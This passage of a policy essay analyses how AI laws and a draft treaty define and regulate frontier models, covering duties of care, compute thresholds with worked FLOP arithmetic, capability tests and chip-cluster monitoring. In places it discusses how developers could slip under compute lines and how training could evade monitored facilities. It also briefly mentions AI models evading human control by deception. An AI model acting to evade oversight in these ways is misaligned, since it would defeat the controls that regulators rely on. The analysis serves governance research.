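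A court in this position usually looks at how the defendant behaved. SB 1047 listed four things for it to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk. A company can plan around these factors. Each developer also had to make its protocol specific enough for an outsider to check, so the bill used a standard to make developers write their own rules. Comparing developers with each other is less useful if every company at the frontier is careless, but negligence law can hold a company liable even when it follows common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. SB 1047 likewise made the comparison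 with other developers relevant but not conclusive.

Laws that impose criminal penalties must be more precise. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the American Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that applied to crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". It objected mainly that judges had to estimate the risk posed by an imagined, typical version of the crime. The court did not generally object to terms such as "substantial risk" when a judge applies them to what somebody actually did. By that reasoning, a ban on releasing a model that has failed its tests is easier to defend in court than a ban on training one that might turn out to be dangerous. The American laws discussed here impose civil penalties, for which courts tolerate vaguer wording.

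Supporters of duties of care also point to safety cases, which several hazardous industries use. Britain introduced them for offshore oil and gas after the explosion of the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator identifies the major hazards, describes its precautions, and argues in writing that it has made the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. This means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, must accept the case before the platform can operate. It has also published rough limits, under which a worker's risk of death should not normally exceed 1 in 1,000 a year and a risk of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

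So vague duties can govern dangerous work, but this regime depends on accident data and prior official approval, which AI regulators mostly lack. Oil engineers can estimate a risk of 1 in 1,000 from decades of data on leaks, fires and failed valves. A British platform is not allowed to start operating until the regulator agrees, whereas none of the AI laws above requires official approval of a developer's safety argument before training. Legislators could add that requirement, but data on accidents that have never happened will be harder to get.

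### Duties of care between states

A treaty could oblige every state to ensure that its companies do not create unreasonable danger with AI. International law already has duties of this kind. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on Argentina's complaint that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on a river they share. It held that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult Argentina first, but found no breach of its duty to prevent pollution. The court also held that states must assess the environmental impact of such projects, but left the content of the assessment to each country's own law. It could hear the case only because a treaty about the river gave it jurisdiction. States that have not agreed to go to court can usually refuse.

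Without a court, governments have to judge each other. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires its members to take "appropriate steps" to keep nuclear power plants safe. They report to one another at meetings every three years, and the convention has no inspectors or penalties of its own. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to strengthen the duties on existing plants, but the members could not agree on it and in 2015 adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The arrangement spreads good practice among governments that already want safe reactors. Under a similar AI treaty, a government that expects to gain from a less careful AI industry would have little reason to give in to criticism at a meeting.

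Undefined standards work much better when the parties share a court that can interpret them. British law requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the European Commission once argued that this fell short of an EU directive. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2007, which settled that the British standard was acceptable. China and the United States share no court that could settle whether either country's reading of "unreasonable risk" is too lenient or too strict. The reply from negligence law is therefore weaker for a worldwide treaty. The river case suggests a partial remedy, because outsiders can judge compliance with a duty to notify, test or report more easily than with a duty to be careful. A treaty made of such duties would be easier to enforce, though a state could follow all of them and still permit something disastrous.

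### Harm that no court can repair

Negligence law mostly works by making careless people pay for the harm they cause, which gives others a reason to be careful. That incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the defendant owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected liability is at most $100 million, because it cannot pay more than it has. A $300 million precaution that removes the risk would have a net benefit of $700 million overall, but would leave shareholders at least $200 million worse off. If the accident were large enough to destroy the courts as well, the company would not expect to pay even the $100 million.

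Standards also become clearer through repeated cases. After a hundred lawsuits over factory fires, a manufacturer knows roughly what reasonable care means. Waiting for AI catastrophes to clarify the standard in the same way would be unacceptable. A California State Assembly analysis described a dilemma for legislators, in which waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the harm if AI's abilities and risks increase suddenly.

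A duty of care can still help prevent irreparable harm if someone enforces it early. SB 1047 would have allowed financial penalties only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but it would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. The safety protocol and audit reports would have helped officials notice a violation in time. To order an early stop, though, the court would have had to rule on competing forecasts from the developer's and the state's experts, and it might well have been reluctant to halt an expensive project on that basis.

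### One training run under each text

A hypothetical company has yearly revenue of $2 billion and plans to spend $300 million on computing for its next model, enough to bring it under all of these laws. Its current model gives biologists minor help. The next might still be only a good laboratory aid, or it might be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The company's researchers cannot tell which until they have trained it.

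Under SB 1047, the company could have started training without anyone's permission once it had security, a way to shut the model down, and a protocol describing its tests and the conditions for stopping. It did not have to know what the model would become, but it would have broken the law by ignoring the possibility that the model would be dangerous. The attorney general could have sued over a protocol with no serious test for biological abilities. If the finished model could guide the amateur and the safeguards were weak, the company could have used it only for evaluation. For a violation that led to injury, the company could have owed damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the computing bill, or $30 million.

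The RAISE Act as first passed would have allowed the training run, because training did not count as deployment. Its ban on unreasonable risk would have applied only when the company wanted to release the model or use it internally, and by then the company would at least have had test results. If the model's weights had escaped before then, the company would not have violated the ban, but it would have had to report the incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it.

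Under the amended New York act, and similarly under SB 53, what a company has to do depends on the framework it has published. If the framework requires a pause in training when a model reaches a certain score on a biology test, the company has to pause at that score. If it requires only a review by senior managers, the company can hold the review and carry on. The New York act also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies have a reason to promise less, because each further promise adds to their legal risk.

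In the EU, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must consider the virus scenario during development, compare the model with the risk levels the company defined, and stop if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. The Commission can object that the criteria are too lax, but the run does not need its approval beforehand, so the objection may come after the model exists.

Under a law based on the superintelligence statement, the company would need to know whether the run might produce superintelligence. This is a different question, since a model could help to make a virus without outperforming humans at everything, and the company cannot predict even the model's skill in biology. If the law covered only companies that intended to build superintelligence, this one could say it was building a better assistant, much as a buyer of ammonium nitrate can claim to want it for a garden.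 If the law covered every run that might produce superintelligence, doubt alone would stop the company, and somebody would still have to decide how much doubt is enough.

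## Defining the covered models by compute or capability

Most of the AI laws discussed so far define the models they cover by the number of operations used in training. A large part of this measure's appeal is that anyone can calculate it easily, so developers can tell whether a law applies to their model. It is harder to establish whether the measure identifies the dangerous models, and the answer changes as training methods improve.

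### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators want a threshold that a company can check before it starts training a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute suits this purpose better than any other available measure. A company has to reserve and pay for thousands of chips before a large run, so it already has an estimate of the compute it will use. A cloud provider can confirm the figure from its usage records without seeing the model or its data. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold excludes universities and most start-ups. At the low rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million.

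Compute is linked to ability by what researchers call scaling laws. As a developer increases compute, data and the number of weights together, the model's prediction errors fall at a fairly regular rate. Its skill at practical tasks usually improves too, though less smoothly. A company could make its model do badly on a benchmark to escape a rule and lose little, but if it cuts compute and keeps the same methods, it gets a weaker model.

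The usual estimate of six operations per weight per fragment of text, or token, holds for "dense" models, in which every weight helps to process every token. In symbols it is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter needs about two operations to process a token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

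6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That amount of training compute is well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but about a third of the 10²⁶ in American state laws. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

The formula is easy to misapply. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any given token, and only those should count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but used 37 billion of them for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. With 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU line. Someone who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model far above it.

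The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula only for some dense models. A developer may instead estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 117 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Under either method, the estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler thought the details of measurement mattered little, because the compute of large training runs was growing about fourfold a year and frontier developers would soon pass any threshold. The details matter more to a company that wants to keep its model just below the threshold.

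Researchers and lawmakers also disagree about which operations to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only pretraining, the long first run on broad data. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only pretraining too, because later training usually added about 1% and many other companies repeat it for their own versions. The EU counts later training as well, along with the generation of artificial training data that are not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 such samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The EU excludes tests and failed experiments. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 1% figure dates from 2024, before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason, so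 whether the law counts later training now affects the total more.

### The American definitions

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares later definitions with the two in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The first defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its abilities. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

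A company planning a training run could not have applied that test, because it had no model to examine. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the order instead covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, but state legislators had already taken up the 10²⁶ figure.

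California's SB 1047 used a compute threshold in two different ways. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was either trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. After opponents complained that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered a model only if it both took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and used compute that cost more than $100 million.

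Suppose that in 2028 a developer matches the best models of 2024 with a tenth of their compute. The May text would have covered the new model, but the final text would not. The same would be true of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations if cheaper chips had cut the cost of that run to $60 million. The drafters had first kept better algorithms from taking models out of the bill's scope, then gave up that protection to keep small companies out of scope as chips became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold.

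*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats the cost condition as irrelevant in the short term because a run above 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million. That cost depends on the price of computing. At Heim and Koessler's rate, spending $100 million would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 dropped the cost condition. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same pattern, and Illinois legislators used the same compute figure in SB 315. Starting in 2027, a California state department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

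### The European definition

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to transcribe speech does not count, even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task. When the guidelines came out, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

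The duties aimed at large-scale danger begin at a higher compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 51*), a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross this threshold, and may contest the presumption in the same notice by arguing that the model is weaker than its compute suggests. The company has to comply while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission considers what the model could do without them.

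The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists those on parameters, data and compute. The others, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A modest model used in thousands of companies' products can therefore come under scrutiny for its reach alone.

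Under the American definition, a model counts as frontier if and only if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. In Europe, exceeding the European threshold creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below it. The European definition is therefore more adaptable but less predictable.

A less obvious weakness of the European definition is that it may stop covering dangerous models once they become ordinary. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission expects that level to rise. A model that can help an amateur make a virus in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, but by then its developer may be able to show that it is far behind the most advanced models. The Commission could still designate it, though the standard for designation is also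 equivalence to the most advanced models. The advantage of a rising threshold is that it keeps the number of covered companies manageable.

Lawmakers also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model above, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the original has systemic risk and the company cannot know or estimate its compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The final SB 1047 set its threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million, and applied it only to modifications of models the bill already covered.

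### The linked limits in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty that puts the call for a ban on superintelligence into legal language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could test for that, the draft adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The presumption applies even if a company claims to be working on a better assistant, which removes the main difficulty with purpose-based definitions.

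| Text | Compute line (FLOP) | What else decides coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for mainly biological data | Commerce Department was to write fuller conditions |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10²⁶ | Or performance like that of a 10²⁶ model of 2024 |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | And compute costing over $100 million |
| SB 53; RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
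| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Developer can contest; Commission can designate models below |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²² for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban | Ban above 10²³ on further training of older models |

The treaty's limits are much lower than those in the laws because they serve a different purpose. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow training below 10²² freely. It sets a limit of 10²³ for further training because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025, many with open weights. No treaty could recall those models, but it could forbid large improvements to them. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ model, which no American state law covers, is at 36 times the treaty's limit.

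A limit on training is of little use if anybody can break it at home. The draft therefore requires monitoring of any linked group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 "H100-equivalents"), which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold follows from the compute limits. At the low numerical precision now common in training, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Half of that is a realistic average, so 16 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

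- 10²² FLOP takes 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

Someone with an unmonitored cluster could exceed the approval line in just over a week. It would take about 73 days to break the ban on further training of older models above 10²³, and two years to break the ban on new training above 10²⁴. Hobbyists rarely own that many chips, and inspectors would find an even lower limit much harder to enforce.

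Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which name a compute figure for a ban. The figures range a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The range partly reflects different judgments about how much useful AI to give up, but it also shows that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede this and set their limit low because one that is too high could be fatal.

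### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better data, designs and training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take C ÷ gᵗ after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain. At that rate, matching the ability of today's 10²⁶ model three years from now would take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and American thresholds. With a sixfold gain, it would take about 4.6 × 10²³, which is also below the draft treaty's limit.

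The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a doubling of effective compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. A sixfold yearly gain is therefore a pessimistic assumption, slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' range, but a law meant to last should still work under it.

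| Yearly gain | Compute needed after 3 years for what now takes 10²⁶ | Years until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 |

These estimates measure how well models predict text. Nobody has shown that the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as planning a cyberattack, falls at the same speed. Progress also comes in jumps. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowers the threshold slightly each year could fall two years behind after one such advance.

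The same trend would weaken the treaty's limits. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a moratorium on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft used the same figure two years later, by which time a threefold yearly gain would have made a run of that size as effective as one about nine times larger in 2023. After four more years at that rate, 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what now takes 10²⁴, and sixteen H100s could supply that much compute in nine days. The draft therefore restricts research into training methods as well as training itself.

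Lowering the compute threshold every year would keep up with improvements in algorithms but cover more and more small developers. According to Heim and Koessler, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so even a fixed threshold gradually reaches companies with less money. They also saw reasons to raise it, for instance if models above it turn out to be harmless. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary, whereas the American states have put theirs in statutes. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that an agency can update a definition faster and with more expertise, but that courts can overturn an agency's rule on grounds that would not defeat a statute. American courts have recently become less willing to defer to agencies, so a quick update may also be vulnerable in court. Every government that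 joined a treaty would have to give the treaty body the same power to update the definition.

### Reasoning and distillation

Some gains in ability hardly appear in the training compute count. A "reasoning" model writes out its working before it answers, and usually does better on hard problems when it writes more. This computation takes place when someone uses the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a million tokens of working, or one 45-millionth of its training compute. Even a thousand times as much working would use a negligible amount of compute by the law's standards.

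Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thought the shift from pretraining to reasoning could undermine the main AI laws just as they came into force. He cited reports that leading companies were turning to reasoning because larger pretraining runs had brought disappointing returns. If so, ability would come from many sources, more companies would reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer locate the frontier by tracking the largest computing clusters. Other experts disputed at the time that pretraining had reached its limits. Even if they were right, improvements made after pretraining add to the gains from pretraining itself. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original compute. At the upper estimate, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, twice the American threshold.

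Distillation is another way under the line. A developer has a large "teacher" model write answers and trains a smaller "student" on them, so the student acquires part of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters:

- Writing the tokens takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
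- Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The total is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate the training tokens, unless the tokens are public, but explicitly exclude the compute used to train the teacher. This exclusion is reasonable because otherwise a tiny student of a large teacher would carry the teacher's full count. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the student above would cost about $1.4 million, which is below that threshold.

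### How the number drifts from the danger

Compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, which tend to mean more ability, which tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy because each link is loose. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until the skill appeared quite abruptly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as either right or wrong. Even if they do, this makes little difference to a regulator, since a recipe for a virus also either works or fails. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals and networks would cope.

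A proxy can also become less accurate because people respond to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Heim and Koessler reply that compute is hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it gets a worse model. This holds as long as the methods stay the same. But under an American state law, a company at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a reason to spend its next $10 million on distillation or longer reasoning and leave its training total unchanged. It would then improve its model without the state learning of it.

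Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should only be a first filter. Crossing a compute threshold should trigger light duties such as notification and testing, and regulators should base any heavier requirements on the test results. Little is lost if a harmless weather model crosses a threshold that only requires a letter to the regulator. The MIRI draft uses compute for an outright ban, which Heim and Koessler advise against. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they know of no reliable way to predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Their draft allows exceptions, for example for medical or self-driving systems, if the treaty's technical body approves them. Whether a compute-based ban is acceptable therefore depends on how likely one thinks it is that the next large model will be catastrophic. For someone who thinks this very unlikely, the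 loss of useful models would outweigh the ban's benefit, and a better proxy than compute would not change that much.

### Testing for the dangerous ability itself

A law could instead cover any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing. Such tests measure the danger more directly than any count of operations. In one, novices attempt a laboratory task with the model's help while another group uses only the internet, and the difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helped. In others, the model has to break into a practice network or complete a long research project alone. A bad result could trigger tighter security, limits on who may use the model, or a ban on release.

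Regulators also cannot use capability tests to decide whether a developer may start training, because the model does not exist yet. By the time results arrive, employees may already be using the model, or thieves may have copied it. Developers can test at intervals during a run and extrapolate from smaller models, and the European Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence when a company contests its classification. The draft treaty would let inspectors examine a partly trained model and pause the run. Under both arrangements, officials still rely on the compute count to identify which runs to watch.

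A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents the tasks, stores notes and controls what the model sees at each step. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory of a game. A law that applied to models scoring above 80% would have covered GPT-6 Astra when tested with the second harness but not with the first.

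Lawmakers could prescribe the standard harness, which makes comparisons between models fair, but an attacker would use the best harness available and could build a better one after the test. A safety test should therefore try hard to bring out whatever the model can do, and Heim and Koessler want evaluators to give it extra training for this purpose. The developer knows best how to do this, but also has the most to lose from a high score. An independent tester would need time, money and access to the weights to do this equally well.

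Capability tests can also be too easy to measure the most capable models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. No one could therefore have determined whether a law with a 40-hour threshold covered that model. Below 16 hours, the results still depend on the statistical method. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A correction of that size could move a model across a legal threshold even though the model itself had not changed.

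These problems are worse across borders. Two governments that agree on 10²⁵ FLOP and on what to count will usually get the same answer for the same model. If they agree only on "dangerous biological capability", each can choose its own test, harness and pass mark. The UN's manual for explosives shows that governments can share a set of tests, but the properties of an explosive don't change while laboratories debate how to test it. A shared manual for AI would need new tests several times a year, and governments would have to agree in advance to accept the tests that a designated body chose.

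### Covering the developer instead of the model

The difficulties with both measures have led some writers to give up on defining the covered models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI. The rules would cover a company based on a characteristic of its business as a whole, such as its spending on AI research and development.

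They argued that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, not from any single model. A company may use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, fail to protect its weights, or let a few insiders misuse what it has built. Rules for the company can cover all of these risks without defining where one model ends and the next begins. The definition also holds up better when the technology changes, because a company that moves $1 billion from pretraining to reasoning or distillation still has the same research budget. It excludes start-ups and universities, and leaves the regulator with perhaps a dozen companies to get to know.

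California and New York have adopted part of this idea through the $500 million revenue condition, although a company must also have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Revenue is easier to audit than spending, but companies often earn it long after they do the research. Safe Superintelligence, which a former chief scientist of OpenAI co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product. A revenue test would have missed the company, which a spending test might have covered.

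A spending test needs a definition of AI research and development, so it doesn't fully avoid the problem of defining AI in law. A carmaker that works on driver assistance or a bank that builds fraud detectors may spend more on AI than a small frontier laboratory. Tax authorities have argued with companies for decades about what spending qualifies for research credits. An owner could also divide the work among several companies, each below the spending threshold. SB 53 guards against this by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, which works for subsidiaries but less well for a loose partnership between independent firms.

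Small developers are the more serious gap. The companies that spend most will probably be first to reach a given ability, and for a while the rules will cover everyone who has it. As compute gets cheaper and methods improve, others will reach it with far less money, and a definition by size is designed to exclude them. This may be tolerable if the large companies' early experience shows how to defend against a danger before it spreads, but that experience won't help if one small laboratory can do irreparable harm.

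Company accounts are also a poor basis for a treaty. A government laboratory has no revenue, and a state that wants to hide its research budget can list it as defence spending. Even honest governments would have to convert currencies and adjust for engineers' salaries, which differ several times over between countries. Defining covered models by their developer suits national rules that promote safer practice among a few known companies, but an agreement meant to stop everyone, including armies, would still have to specify which systems are banned.

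## Restricting research itself

MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence restricts some research as well as large training runs, because better training methods would gradually make any compute limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think a lasting halt is impossible without it.

If AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, inspectors would have to lower the draft's monitoring limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three to preserve the same protection. Eventually they would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible. A sudden advance like the transformer could also make the limits obsolete with little warning. So could a way of building AI that needs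 far fewer chips than deep learning, the training of large neural networks used for today's frontier models.

### How far better algorithms can replace compute

New methods threaten a compute limit less if they work well only in large training runs. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations of that period from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that those they didn't test explained less than another tenfold.

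Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more as training grows. The LSTM, the main design before the transformer, needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, it would take nearly seven years before one H100 could do the work of 16, compared with two and a half years at the threefold rate. A compute limit alone might therefore slow progress, because researchers working under it could not benefit from methods that help only at large scale.

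This evidence also has limits. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests another explanation, that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were doing large runs. Researchers confined to small runs would presumably look for methods suited to small runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test results, leaves the question of scale to future work. The case for restricting research is weaker than a simple threefold trend implies, but a treaty meant to last for decades would give people a strong reason to find methods that undermine it.

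### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft applies only to research that "would materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or would make it harder to check that members are keeping the treaty. It lists four categories:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computing it needs
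- methods for training a model outside monitored facilities, for instance across many scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip research is on the list because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide, and because a simpler manufacturing process could produce chips that nobody tracks.

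The draft allows and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities".

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but the government must monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research must stop, and members may not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it, even if the work is split between countries.

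The division also answers researchers' questions about the boundary and can revise it. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can move the boundary immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

Article VIII attaches no figures to "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically". In Kaplow's terms it is a standard, and the division would have to turn it into rules. This lets the definition keep up with the technology, but it also means a project can be lawful when it starts and prohibited a few weeks later.

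### Three projects under the draft

A hospital team that trains a model to find tumours on lung scans is clearly exempt. But the hospital may have few labelled scans, and the team may invent a way to learn from a tenth as many examples. If that method also works for language models, it could fall into the first category, even though the team was only interested in tumours.

Article VIII is meant to stop projects like a university group's work on training language models with less compute. Suppose the group's method makes the same compute go 12% further. Nobody would call that dramatic, but ten such gains multiply to 3.1, more than a year's progress at the threefold rate. In practice gains overlap, and Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements whose separate effects multiplied to 21.7 yielded only 7.9 when combined. Even so, much of the steady progress that worries Scher and colleagues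 could consist of steps too small to be covered by the word "dramatically". The division could close this gap by prohibiting all work on training efficiency, but that ban would be much wider than the text suggests.

The hardest case is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Suppose a safety team starts a project that looks harmless and finds the components a model uses when it deceives people, but the same finding shows how to train an equally able model with a third of the compute. Article VIII restricts research according to its effect, so the team's good intentions are no defence. Another article requires governments to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. If the finding were contained, other safety researchers might be unable to check it or use it to detect deception, unless the division could separate the useful part from the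 dangerous part. Article VIII exempts specific applications but not safety research, even though the treaty is supposed to give safety research time to succeed.

Developers can evade a definition based on purpose by claiming a harmless aim. A definition based on effects prevents this, but it requires researchers to predict what they will discover.

### Secret knowledge and voluntary pauses

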